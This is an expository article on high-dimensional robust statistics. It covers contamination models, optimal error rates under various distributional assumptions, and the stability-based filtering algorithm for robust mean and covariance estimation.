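# Distributional assumptions in robust learning: what Gaussian, mixture, hypercontractive and sub-Gaussian conditions buy

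## Corrupted data and the assumptions made about the clean part

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is wrong. The field dates from the 1960s, when John Tukey and Peter Huber began to study how standard methods behave when a few per cent of the observations come from outside the population of interest. Since 2016, a newer, algorithmic branch in theoretical computer science has studied the same problem for data with hundreds or thousands of coordinates per point. It assumes the worst case, in which an adversary who knows the algorithm chooses the corrupted points. Every guarantee therefore rests on an assumption about the remaining points, for instance that they follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, or merely that their variance is finite. That assumption determines how small the error can be and, as later work found, how long the computation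 takes.

The standard test problem is estimating a mean. The average of n points drawn from a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction misses the true mean by about √(d/n), and no other estimate does better. But moving a single point far enough can shift the average by any distance. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane, gives two practical reasons to care about such points. Biological datasets contain natural outliers, and machine-learning systems face data poisoning, in which somebody plants fake examples in the training set.

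### What the adversary may do

Inliers are the points that follow the assumed distribution, and outliers are the points the adversary supplied. The contamination rate ε is the fraction of the data that the adversary controls.

In Huber contamination, proposed by Huber in 1964, each point comes from the inlier distribution D with probability 1−ε and from another distribution E with probability ε. The adversary chooses E freely but without seeing the sample, so the algorithm receives independent draws from the mixture (1−ε)D + εE. Strong contamination allows a stronger adversary, which inspects all n points drawn from D and then replaces any εn of them with arbitrary points. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) separates the advantage of reacting to the actual sample from that of being able to delete inliers as well as insert outliers. Deletion matters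 because, for example, removing points from the right-hand tail lowers the mean of the remaining inliers.

A model of intermediate strength uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The adversary replaces D with any distribution within total variation distance ε of it, and the algorithm gets independent draws from the replacement. This adversary can both add and remove probability mass, but it must choose the replacement before the samples are drawn. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) dates the total variation model to a year after Huber's and strong contamination to 2016.

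The strong contamination model covers the total variation model, up to a small increase in ε. If a distribution is within total variation distance ε of D, one can jointly draw a point from each, called a coupling, so that the two points differ with probability at most ε. So n draws from the nearby distribution are equivalent to n draws from D with about εn of them replaced. The University of Washington lecture notes *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025) show that the number replaced exceeds (1+c)εn only with probability exponentially small in c²εn. Bahng and Zhang (2026) point out in *Robust Statistics* that the theory therefore applies even without an adversary, since an algorithm that tolerates strong contamination of Gaussian data also works on uncorrupted data that are only approximately Gaussian.

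### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose the analyst's assumptions allow two distributions, P and Q, within total variation distance ε of each other. The adversary does nothing if the true distribution is P, and changes an ε fraction of the data so that they follow P if it is Q. The analyst sees draws from P either way, so cannot tell which distribution is the true one, even with unlimited data and computing power. Any estimate of the mean is therefore wrong by at least half the distance between the two means in at least one of the cases.

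The argument extends to distributions P and Q that are up to 2ε apart in total variation distance. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* has the adversary aim for the halfway distribution (P+Q)/2, which is then within ε of both. A Huber adversary, who can only add data, can make P and Q indistinguishable when they are up to ε/(1−ε) apart. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so once ε reaches one half, either adversary can make any two distributions indistinguishable. Guarantees therefore need ε below one half unless the algorithm may return several candidate answers.

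Without any assumptions about the clean distribution, the error in estimating its mean can be arbitrarily large. Let P be any distribution with mean zero, and let Q be P with an ε share of its mass moved to a point at distance M. P and Q are within ε of each other, but their means differ by about εM, and M can be as large as we like.

Such a Q may still be tractable when there is no adversary. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes a family of distributions on the line in which exactly one value, the mean, has positive probability, and that probability is ε. With clean data, the analyst can find the mean by waiting until some number appears twice. An adversary who moves those repeated points elsewhere removes all the sample's information about the mean.

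At the opposite extreme, if every allowed distribution puts all its mass on one point, the majority value is the exact answer. Useful assumptions lie between these extremes. Assuming only a bounded range usually gives a weak guarantee in high dimensions. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) explain in *Resilience* that if the inliers fit in a region of diameter ρ, the error is of order ερ, but ρ typically grows with the dimension d. For example, opposite corners of a unit cube are √d apart. The theory instead restricts how much mass may lie far out in any one direction.

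### How far an ε share of the mass can go

Four assumptions recur throughout the subject, each stronger than the one before once constants are set aside:

- *Bounded covariance*: the variance in every direction is at most 1.
- *Bounded k-th moments*: in every direction, the average of the k-th power of the distance from the mean is at most 1, for some k ≥ 2. (Hypercontractivity, a variant, measures this moment against the variance in the same direction.)
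- *Sub-Gaussian*: in every direction, the m-th moment grows with m no faster than a Gaussian's, up to a constant factor. Put differently, the tails are no heavier than Gaussian tails.
- *Gaussian*: the exact bell curve, here with variance 1 in every direction and only the mean unknown.

Under each assumption, the smallest possible error comes from moving an ε fraction of the mass as far as that assumption allows.

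Suppose the clean data has bounded covariance, which in one dimension means variance at most 1. Let P put all its mass at zero, and let Q put mass 1−ε at zero and ε at 1/√ε. Q has mean ε · 1/√ε = √ε and variance 1−ε, so both distributions satisfy the assumption. They are ε apart in total variation distance, but their means differ by √ε.

If the k-th moment is bounded by 1, a mass of ε can sit no further out than about ε^(−1/k), because ε times the k-th power of the distance can be at most 1. The mean therefore shifts by at most about ε · ε^(−1/k) = ε^(1−1/k), which is again √ε for k = 2.

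These shifts are also the worst possible. Bahng and Zhang give the proof for bounded variance. They couple the two distributions so that their draws differ with probability at most ε. Only the draws that differ contribute to the difference in means, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds by a constant times the standard deviation times √ε. Using Hölder's inequality instead gives a bound of order ε^(1−1/k).

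Suppose the inliers are assumed to be sub-Gaussian. Let P be the standard Gaussian, and let Q be P with the top ε of its probability mass moved to the centre. That mass was originally at a distance of roughly √(2 log(1/ε)), so moving it lowers the mean by an amount of order ε√log(1/ε). With ε = 0.01, the cut falls at 2.33 standard deviations and the mean drops by 0.027. Q's tails are no heavier than Gaussian ones, so both distributions satisfy the assumption.

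An analyst who knows that the inliers are exactly Gaussian would notice the missing tail, so the adversary has to make one full Gaussian look like another. Two Gaussians with means t apart are at total variation distance about 0.4t. Means closer than roughly 2.5ε are therefore indistinguishable, and the unavoidable error is of order ε.

| Assumption on the inliers | Smallest possible error | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.001 |
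|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | √ε | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| Bounded k-th moments, k = 4 | ε^(1−1/k) | 0.032 | 0.0056 |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.0026 |
| Gaussian | ε | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The errors are in standard deviations, with constants omitted. At one per cent contamination, the error falls by a factor of ten from the weakest assumption to the strongest. Going from two moments to four cuts it by a factor of about 3.2, as much as the two remaining steps together. Because constants are omitted, the rates show how the error falls as ε falls but do not reliably rank the assumptions at a single ε. For example, log-concave distributions (those whose density has a concave logarithm, such as the Laplace distribution) have a limit of ε log(1/ε), which is 0.046 at ε = 0.01. This is more than the entry for fourth moments, even though every log-concave distribution with unit variance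 has a fourth moment below a fixed constant.

More data does not reduce the errors in the table. The total error in d dimensions is the sampling error √(d/n) plus the table entry, which Kamath calls the cost of contamination. For a Gaussian in 100 dimensions with ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at a million points, and more data beyond that helps very little.

In one dimension, simple estimators reach the limits on accuracy. Changing an ε fraction of the points moves the median to between the (1/2−ε)- and (1/2+ε)-quantiles of the clean distribution, which for a Gaussian are both within order ε of the mean. For skewed distributions, the median differs from the mean even without corruption, so a better choice is the truncated mean, which discards slightly more than an ε fraction of the points at each end and averages the rest. According to *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the error of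 the truncated mean is at most the largest shift in the true mean that deleting slightly more than a 2ε fraction of the probability mass could cause, and essentially any method needs some condition limiting this kind of shift.

### Whether seeing the sample helps the adversary

In the constructions behind the table, the adversary doesn't need to see the data, because it replaces one distribution with another and can do so in advance. The median and the truncated mean reach the same limits even against an adversary who sees the whole sample. Seeing the sample therefore helps the adversary by at most a constant factor in mean estimation. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) report in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that the same seems to hold for covariance estimation and linear regression.

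They also found that it fails for mean testing, where the analyst only has to decide whether a Gaussian's mean is zero or at least α away from zero. With clean data this takes about √d/α² points, far fewer than the d/α² needed to estimate the mean to the same accuracy. Up to logarithmic factors, the requirement rises to dε²/α⁴ against an adaptive adversary, who sees the sample, when the dimension is large. Against an oblivious adversary, who does not see the sample, it is dε³/α⁴, smaller by a factor of ε. The tester that achieves this saving is too slow to run, and evidence suggests that no fast tester can achieve it. Still, if an adversary without access to the data really is weaker, keeping a training set secret is a partial defence against poisoning.

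*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) limits how much an algorithm can gain from keeping its sample secret from the adversary. Any algorithm that withstands an oblivious adversary can be made to withstand an adaptive one by collecting a larger dataset, letting the adaptive adversary corrupt it, and running the algorithm on a random subsample. The adversary must act before the subsample is drawn, so any careful coordination among its outliers is mostly lost. The larger dataset need only be polynomially bigger, and in the theorem its size grows with the fourth power of the original sample size and the square of the logarithm of the number of values a data point can take.

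For some problems, that logarithm determines whether learning is possible at all. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) study a class of distributions on an infinite domain, taken from earlier work. They prove that no algorithm can learn this class from any number of samples when the adversary adds points adaptively, although one can when the adversary adds them obliviously. Each distribution in the class spreads part of its mass evenly over a finite set of numbers and puts the small remainder on one point, an indicator that identifies the set. With clean data, a learner only needs to sample until the indicator appears.

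Suppose the true set is enormous. The adaptive adversary looks at the sample, picks a much smaller set that contains every number in it, and adds that set's indicator. If the true set is small, the adversary adds the indicator of a big set containing it. Either way, the learner has two indicators, both consistent with everything it has seen. An oblivious adversary cannot do this when the true set is enormous, because it would have to guess a small set that covers a sample not yet drawn. This fits with an earlier result in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024), that any class learnable from clean data is also learnable under oblivious additions, though not under deletions. Lechner and colleagues call the problem "somewhat contrived", which seems fair. It also doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, because the logarithm in their result is infinite on an infinite domain.

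*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies the simplest decision, telling apart two fully specified distributions, and proves that adaptive and oblivious adversaries force comparable sample sizes after a slight rescaling of ε.

With labelled data, the gap between adversaries can again be large, and here a distributional assumption creates it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversary who may rewrite a random subset of the examples (malicious noise) with one who chooses which examples to rewrite (nasty noise, the labelled version of strong contamination). When a learner must cope with every possible distribution of inputs, efficient algorithms can tolerate essentially the same rate of both. When the inputs follow one fixed distribution, the tolerable rate of malicious noise can exceed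 that of nasty noise by an arbitrarily large factor, provided that one-way functions exist, which is the basic assumption of cryptography. For learners that ignore contradictory pairs (the same input with both labels), the factor is at most about two. The benefit of knowing the input distribution can therefore depend on the adversary not choosing which examples to corrupt.

Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, instead studied how far corruption moves the estimate from its value on the clean sample. For any estimator of a Gaussian mean that is optimal on clean data, an adaptive adversary can force a movement of at least order ε + √(εd/n). The second term appears even when a random ε fraction of the points is replaced with fresh draws from the same Gaussian.

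### The classical medians in many dimensions

The one-dimensional problem was solved decades ago. The median can be extended to d dimensions in several ways, but before 2016 each was either too inaccurate or too slow to compute.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. Each coordinate is off by about ε, so the errors across d coordinates combine to a distance of about ε√d. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, that distance is about one standard deviation, 100 times the error listed in the table.

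The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Fast algorithms compute it, but Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) observed in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* that it has the same flaw. The cause is that nearly all Gaussian points in high dimension lie at distance about √d from their mean. Suppose each data point pulls on the estimate with one unit of force. If a fraction ε of the points are outliers far off in one direction, their pull, averaged over all the data, is ε. When the estimate drifts a distance t that way, the inliers pull it back, but each is about √d away and mostly off to the side, so their average restoring force is only about t/√d. The two forces balance when t is about ε√d.

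Discarding distant points does no better. The cut-off has to be at least √d or it would remove the inliers too, so the adversary can place all its points just inside it, on one side. Each of these points is about as far from the centre as a typical inlier, but together they shift the average by ε√d.

Tukey's median avoids the factor √d by using one direction at a time. The depth of a point is the smallest fraction of the data on one side of any flat cut through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. If the inliers are Gaussian, every cut through the true mean leaves half of them on each side, so the mean has depth at least 1/2−ε even after the adversary has acted. For a point at distance t from the mean, the cut perpendicular to the line joining them has on its far side the fraction of a Gaussian beyond t standard deviations, plus at most ε of outliers. Once t exceeds a small multiple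 of ε, this total is below 1/2−ε and the point cannot be the deepest. The error is therefore of order ε in any dimension, given enough samples.

But computing the Tukey median of an arbitrary set of points is NP-hard, and no known method does it in time polynomial in the dimension. Other optimal estimators are also too slow in high dimensions. One computes a one-dimensional estimate along each of exponentially many directions and combines the results with a huge linear program. Steinhardt and colleagues' method works under any of the assumptions in the table. They call a set of points resilient if deleting any small fraction of it barely changes its mean. Their method searches for a large resilient subset of the corrupted data, which takes exponential time. Any such subset shares most of its points with the true inliers, so its mean must be close to theirs.

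Kamath quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that the robust methods then available could not handle even medium-sized regression problems, "with a 2000 by 50 matrix or so". This did not change until 2016, when two groups independently published polynomial-time estimators. Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart reached an error of order ε√log(1/ε) for Gaussian data, with no dependence on the dimension. That is a logarithmic factor above the optimum, and there is evidence that no efficient algorithm can remove this factor under strong contamination. Lai and colleagues obtained ε√log d, and their code took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions. Both groups examined the data's covariance instead of searching through all directions. The first group called one of its algorithms a filtering method, and the technique is still called filtering.

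## Stability: the sample condition behind filtering

The 2016 estimators work on any sample whose inliers have a property called stability, whatever distribution those inliers came from. The distributional assumption is used only to guarantee stability, and the rest of the argument concerns a fixed set of points.

Diakonikolas and Kane give the standard definition. Let μ be the true mean, and suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction (identity covariance). A finite set of points is (ε, δ)-stable, for some δ ≥ ε, if every subset containing at least a 1−ε fraction of it meets two conditions:

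- *Mean condition*: the subset's mean is within δ of μ.
- *Variance condition*: in every direction, the subset's average squared distance from μ is within δ²/ε of 1.

The definition covers every large subset because a strong adversary chooses which inliers to delete. The tolerances for the mean and covariance are linked because, if an ε share of the points lies δ/ε from the mean on one side, deleting them changes the mean by about δ and the variance by about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε. Some later work, such as *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026), instead uses separate parameters for the two.

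### Outliers that move the mean inflate the variance

Suppose the inliers are Gaussian in d = 100 dimensions with mean zero and identity covariance. The adversary controls 5% of the points and places them all 10 units from the origin along the first axis. A typical inlier is also about √100 = 10 from the origin, so no rule based on length can pick out the outliers. The outliers shift the sample mean by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The gap between the two groups also adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance along the first axis, bringing it to 5.7, compared with about 1 in any direction perpendicular to it.

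Now suppose the adversary moves the outliers in to 2 units and fills their other 99 coordinates with Gaussian noise, so that their lengths stay typical. The gap now adds only 0.19 to the variance. That is hard to notice because, in a clean sample of 10,000 points with 100 coordinates, chance alone pushes the largest variance in any direction to about 1.2. But the shift in the mean has also dropped, to 0.1.

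The adversary could also keep the outliers at 10 units but spread them evenly over all 100 axes. The outliers then add about 0.05 to the variance along each axis, replacing what the missing inliers would have contributed, so the covariance looks uncorrupted. The mean moves by only 0.05 in total. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an algorithm only has to find the outliers that pull the mean in the same direction.

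If an ε fraction of outliers shifts the mean by Δ, they must lie Δ/ε away on average, which adds about ε(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. The main lemma therefore uses the variance to bound the error in the mean. If the inliers are stable and the corrupted sample's variance is at most 1+λ in every direction, the sample mean is within a constant times δ + √(ελ) of μ.

The proof splits the corrupted sample into the surviving inliers and the outliers. Let D be the distance between the means of the two groups. Along the line joining those means, the variance of the whole sample is

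(1−ε) × (inlier variance) + ε × (outlier variance) + ε(1−ε)D².

Whichever inliers the adversary deleted, the variance condition ensures that the inlier term is not much below 1 − δ²/ε, and the outlier variance cannot be negative. If the total is at most 1+λ, then εD² is at most a constant times λ + ε + δ²/ε. Multiplying by ε and taking square roots bounds εD by a constant times √(ελ) + ε + δ, and since ε is no larger than δ, the ε term can be absorbed into δ. The outliers shift the sample mean from the inliers' mean by exactly εD, and the mean condition puts the inliers' mean within δ of μ. Adding the two distances gives the lemma.

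This makes the high-dimensional problem tractable. The Tukey median requires a search over all directions, and no known method avoids it. Standard software can quickly find the direction of largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the sample's covariance matrix. The variance in that direction is the top eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is below 1 plus a constant times δ²/ε, the analyst can report the sample mean, with an error of order δ, without identifying any outliers.

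### The filter

If the top eigenvalue is too large, outliers must be responsible, because the variance condition also limits the inliers' variance from above. The filter then works as follows:

1. Compute the sample mean, the covariance matrix and its top eigenvector v.
2. If the variance along v is at most 1 plus a constant times δ²/ε, return the sample mean.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the sample mean, measured along v.
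4. Remove points with extreme scores and return to step 1.

In the example with outliers at 10 units, v lies close to the first axis. The outliers are 9.5 from the sample mean along v, while only about one inlier in 300,000 is more than 5 away. A cut at 5 therefore removes the outliers and almost no inliers. The second round ends with a variance near 1 in every direction.

When the two groups overlap, the filter has to discard some inliers, but it only needs to discard more outliers than inliers. For Gaussian inliers, the tail bound guarantees this. The fraction of inliers more than t from the mean along v is at most about e^(−t²/2), which falls below ε once t exceeds √(2 log(1/ε)). Suppose the sample had at most a few times as many points beyond every cut-off as this bound allows. Then few outliers could lie beyond √(2 log(1/ε)), and they would add at most order ε log(1/ε) to the variance.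 But the filter only reaches step 4 when the excess variance is a large multiple of ε log(1/ε). So some cut-off must have more points beyond it than that, and Diakonikolas and Kane show that at least two-thirds of those points are outliers. Removing the points beyond that cut-off brings the sample closer to the clean one, and the same argument applies in the next round.

If the analyst assumes only bounded covariance, the tail bound is too weak for this. Diakonikolas and Kane instead remove points at random, each with probability proportional to its score. If the inliers hold at most half of the total score, each round removes, on average, at least as many outliers as inliers. The number of outliers still present plus the number of inliers missing therefore does not grow on average. This sum starts at 2εn and is never negative, so the chance that it ever triples is at most one-third. With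 probability at least two-thirds, then, the sample stays within 6εn points of the clean one throughout, which is why the theorem requires stability under deletion of a 6ε fraction.

The remaining step is to choose scores so that the inliers hold at most half of the total. Diakonikolas and Kane score the εn most extreme points along v by their squared distances and give every other point a score of zero. There are at most εn outliers, so the total score is at least the sum of the outliers' squared distances, which makes up most of the excess variance λ. The extreme group contains at most εn inliers, and by the variance condition, deleting them changes the inliers' average squared distance by at most about 2δ²/ε. The inliers therefore hold less than half of the total score if λ exceeds 8δ²/ε. This version, called the universal filter, requires only stability.

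The same argument works with other measures of error. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) measures the error of the mean estimate only along directions with few non-zero coordinates. It keeps the universal filter but replaces the eigenvector computation with a search for sparse directions of high variance.

### The two algorithms of 2016

The filter was one of two methods that Diakonikolas and five co-authors developed in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) and its follow-up. The other assigns weights to the points, none above 1/((1−ε)n), and looks for a weighting with small variance in every direction. Equal weights on the surviving inliers meet these conditions. Finding a suitable weighting is almost a convex optimisation problem, the kind that standard methods solve reliably, but the mean from which the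 variance is measured changes with the weights. Still, whenever a weighting has too much variance along some direction v, that direction yields a linear inequality that the inlier weighting satisfies and the current one violates. The ellipsoid method can use these inequalities to find a suitable weighting in polynomial time, though slowly.

Lai and colleagues used the covariance differently. After they discard extremely distant points, the variances along the eigenvectors of the covariance add up to only slightly more than d. The half of the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues must then have variance close to 1, and the sample mean is already accurate in those directions. The algorithm keeps the sample mean there, projects the data onto the remaining d/2 directions and repeats. Errors accumulate over about log d rounds, which produces the √log d factor in their bound. They also treated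 distributions with bounded fourth moments, where again their error is within a √log d factor of the best possible only when the covariance is a multiple of the identity.

Kamath credits Klivans, Long and Servedio with using ideas similar to filtering along the top eigenvector as early as 2009, to learn linear classifiers, though their version lost a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dimension. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) directly addressed Huber's complaint and aimed to make the new estimators usable. Kamath credits both that paper and Steinhardt and colleagues with efficient estimators that reach √ε error assuming only bounded covariance.

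### Rounds, memory and a limit at one-third

Each round of the randomised filter removes at least the point with the highest score, so the filter eventually stops. Diakonikolas and Kane report that a small constant number of rounds is typically enough on real datasets with planted outliers. In the worst case, most filters may need about d rounds, while newer ones need only a power of log d, according to *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023).

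Using fewer rounds of filtering also saves memory. Each filter can be stored as a direction v and a threshold along it, so a short sequence of filters takes far less space than the data. One such algorithm reads each point once and uses memory nearly proportional to d, where earlier ones needed at least d². But it needs more data, about d²/ε points under bounded covariance and d²/ε² for sub-Gaussian inliers. It also assumes the total variation adversary, who fixes the corrupted distribution before the points are drawn.

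An algorithm can also lower the points' weights step by step to minimise the top eigenvalue, instead of removing points. This problem is not convex, so such a method might get stuck at a poor solution. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, review two earlier results on this. Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Soltanolkotabi showed that every stationary point gives an accurate estimate of the mean. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt then found that this holds only for ε below one-third, and that above it a stationary point can be arbitrarily far from optimal. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson prove that four reweighting methods converge below the same threshold, and their experiments showed the threshold for all four. The one-third limit is specific to these methods, since estimation is possible for ε up to one-half.

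### The δ that each assumption supplies

The filter's error is of order δ, so an assumption is worth as much as the δ it guarantees. For sub-Gaussian inliers with identity covariance, deleting the ε share of points at one end of some direction moves the mean by order ε√log(1/ε). The most damaging deletion for the variance condition removes the ε share farthest out on both sides, which carries order ε log(1/ε) of the variance. That equals δ²/ε for the same δ, so one value serves for both. Diakonikolas and Kane give the following values, with constants and logarithmic factors in the sample size omitted:

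| Assumption on the inliers | δ | Variance tolerance δ²/ε | Points needed | δ and points at ε = 0.05, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | √ε | a constant | d/ε | 0.22; 2,000 |
| Identity covariance, bounded k-th moments | ε^(1−1/k) | ε^(1−2/k) | d/ε^(2−2/k) | 0.11; 8,900 (k = 4) |
| Identity covariance, sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | ε log(1/ε) | d/ε² | 0.087; 40,000 |

Each δ matches the smallest possible error under its assumption. Up to logarithms, each sample size is d/δ², the number of points at which the ordinary sampling error √(d/n) falls to δ. In the last column, twenty times as much data cuts the error by about 60%, but only if the stronger assumption is true. Even when the inliers are exactly Gaussian, the filter achieves only the sub-Gaussian rate, because stability does not use the exact shape of the distribution.

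Earlier proofs treated different moment orders k separately and often gave bounds with extra logarithmic factors. Oliveira and colleagues give a single proof for every k ≥ 2, including non-integer values, without those factors. Their algorithms do not need k or the size of the moments as input, and they achieve the rate for whichever moment bound gives the smallest error.

### Why the better rates need a known covariance

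The last two rows of the table assume identity covariance. If the analyst knows the covariance, this assumption loses no generality, because rescaling the data turns the covariance into the identity. If the covariance is unknown, the filter has no baseline for detecting when a variance is too large.

Suppose the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, and the sample's variance along v is exactly 1. The data may be clean, or the inliers' variance along v may be 0.5, with a fraction ε = 0.001 of outliers 22 units out supplying the rest. In the second case the mean is off by 0.022, more than eight times the sub-Gaussian figure of 0.0026 at this ε. A plot of the data along v would expose the outliers, which are more than 30 standard deviations from the centre of the inliers, but v is hard to find because the covariance matrix gives no reason to look there. The filter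 can guarantee only that the excess variance λ is at most of order 1, and the lemma then gives an error bound of order √ε, however light the inliers' tails are.

With unlimited computing time, the analyst would not need to know the covariance, because resilience would be enough. Resilience, which Steinhardt and colleagues introduced, amounts to the mean condition on its own. They show that it is equivalent to a limit on tails. If deleting an ε fraction can move the mean by at most σ, then in every direction the most extreme ε fraction lies, on average, no more than about σ/ε from the mean. Bounded k-th moments imply resilience with σ of order ε^(1−1/k), whatever the covariance.

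Their exponential-time search for a large resilient subset therefore finds one whose mean is within 2σ of the inliers' mean, so it achieves the errors in the table without requiring the covariance. But resilience provides no quick test, comparable to checking the top eigenvalue, to show that a set is acceptable.

The variance condition provides that test, which requires a baseline. Steinhardt and colleagues also partly linked the two conditions. If deleting any half of a set moves its mean by at most σ, then some half of the set has variance at most a constant times σ² in every direction, and the constant does not depend on the dimension. The corresponding statement for third moments is false because the bound then grows with the dimension. This helps explain why efficient methods so often use the variance condition and have error of order √ε.

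The gap between fast and slow methods looks hard to close. Oliveira and colleagues cite lower bounds for statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages. These bounds suggest that when the covariance is unknown, no efficient algorithm of this type can achieve error below order √ε with fewer than about d² points, even if higher moments are bounded. Sum-of-squares methods can, but they need a stronger moment assumption and a sample size that grows as a higher power of d.

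Partial knowledge of the covariance still helps. Oliveira and colleagues prove that using a covariance estimate whose errors differ by at most τ across directions adds only about √(ετ) to the error. At ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, this adds roughly 0.07, up to constants. An estimation error that is equal in every direction adds nothing, so a covariance of the form σ²I with unknown σ is as good as a known one. With no estimate, τ is of order 1 and the error returns to √ε.

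### Heavy tails: only most of the sample is stable

If bounded covariance is the only assumption, a clean sample may not be stable. For example, suppose a distribution produces, with probability 1/n, a point at distance √(dn) from the mean in a random direction. These points add only 1 to the distribution's variance in each direction. But about 63% of samples of size n contain at least one of them, and a single one adds d to the sample's variance along its own direction. When d = 100, the sample variance in that direction is about 100, while the variance condition allows only a small constant.

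The remedy is to treat such points as outliers, even though no adversary supplied them. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021) prove in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* that, with probability at least 1 − β, one can delete a fraction of order ε + log(1/β)/n of the clean sample and leave a stable set, with δ of order √ε + √(log(1/β)/n) + √(d log d/n). The analyst does not need to know which points to delete. The stable subset only has to exist, because the filter already tolerates a small fraction of bad points.

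The filter therefore also works for a problem with no adversary, estimating the mean of heavy-tailed data with high confidence. Kamath compares the rates in one dimension. With failure probability β, the ordinary average of n points has an error of up to √(1/(βn)), whereas for Gaussian data the error is √(log(1/β)/n). With 10,000 points and β = 0.001, these are 0.32 and 0.026. The classical remedy is the median of means, which splits the data into about log(1/β) groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. In high dimensions it had the same problem as the Tukey median, and until 2018 every method either took exponential time or had a much larger error.

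Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the unmodified filter comes within a factor √log d of the best possible sampling error, and that running it on group averages instead of single points removes that factor. However, the groups must be small enough that outliers corrupt only a small constant fraction of them, which means about 1/ε points each. The averages then have a standard deviation of about √ε, and the error stays at that level even if the inliers are Gaussian.

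*Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2024) explains why methods carry over from one problem to the other by proving that any deterministic estimator that tolerates strong contamination also handles heavy tails. Suppose the estimator gives a good answer on 90% of samples even after an adversary changes εn points. Because the points are drawn independently, all but an exponentially small fraction of samples can be turned into one of those 90% by changing at most εn points. The estimator's failure probability on clean samples therefore shrinks exponentially in n. The argument does not depend on how the estimator works, and it also applies to covariance estimation and regression.

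The converse fails, because Cherapanamjeri and Lee construct an estimator that is optimal for heavy-tailed data but goes wrong if an adversary arranges even a small fraction of the points. It measures the spread of the data in every direction and perturbs its answer by a corresponding amount. Natural heavy tails keep that spread under control, but an adversary can inflate it. Any general method for making heavy-tailed estimators robust would have to work for this one too, so it would have to supply the estimator with data of which at least 99% is already stable, which is what filtering does. The estimator is artificial, and particular heavy-tailed methods may still be robust, but good performance on heavy-tailed data does not prove that they are.

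## What exact Gaussianity adds

The filter uses only bounds on how much of the inliers' mass lies far from the mean. A Gaussian satisfies these bounds, but its mean and covariance also determine the probability of every event, and therefore every higher moment. This helps first when the covariance is unknown, a case in which the filter achieved only an error of √ε.

### Estimating an unknown covariance

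We can assume that the inliers have mean zero, because subtracting data points in pairs gives mean-zero data with twice the covariance, though it also doubles ε. For each point X, the entries of the d×d matrix XXᵀ are the products of pairs of coordinates. The average of this matrix over the inliers is their covariance Σ. Estimating Σ is therefore the same as estimating the mean of a vector with d² coordinates, which is what the filter is designed to do.

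The filter needs a bound on the variance of the products XᵢXⱼ, which depends on the fourth moments of X. Light tails alone do not bound this variance in terms of Σ. For example, a variable that equals 1 or −1 with probability p/2 each and is otherwise zero has variance p, but its square has variance p(1−p), which is far larger than p² when p is small. For a mean-zero Gaussian with variance σ², the square has variance 2σ⁴. Diakonikolas and Kane give the d-dimensional version. If A is a symmetric matrix, the sum of the products XᵢXⱼ weighted by the entries of A has variance 2‖Σ^(1/2)AΣ^(1/2)‖², where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of squared entries. So an upper bound on Σ also bounds the variance of the products.

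The algorithm starts with a crude upper bound on Σ and repeatedly tightens it. Twice the sample covariance works as the first bound, because outliers can inflate a covariance but cannot shrink it by much. After rescaling the data by the current bound, the algorithm filters the products of coordinates, which now have bounded covariance, and estimates Σ with an error of order √ε times the bound. This estimate gives the next, smaller bound. In one dimension, with ε = 0.01, a true variance of 1 and constants ignored, a first bound of 100 drops to 11, then 2.1, then 1.21.

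Once the estimate is within some small δ of Σ, the moment formula also gives the covariance of the products to within order δ, which provides the baseline the filter lacked. Each further round reduces the error from δ to order √(εδ) + ε log(1/ε), and repeated rounds bring it down to order ε log(1/ε). The factor is log(1/ε) rather than its square root because the largest ε fraction of a squared Gaussian's values lie near 2 log(1/ε).

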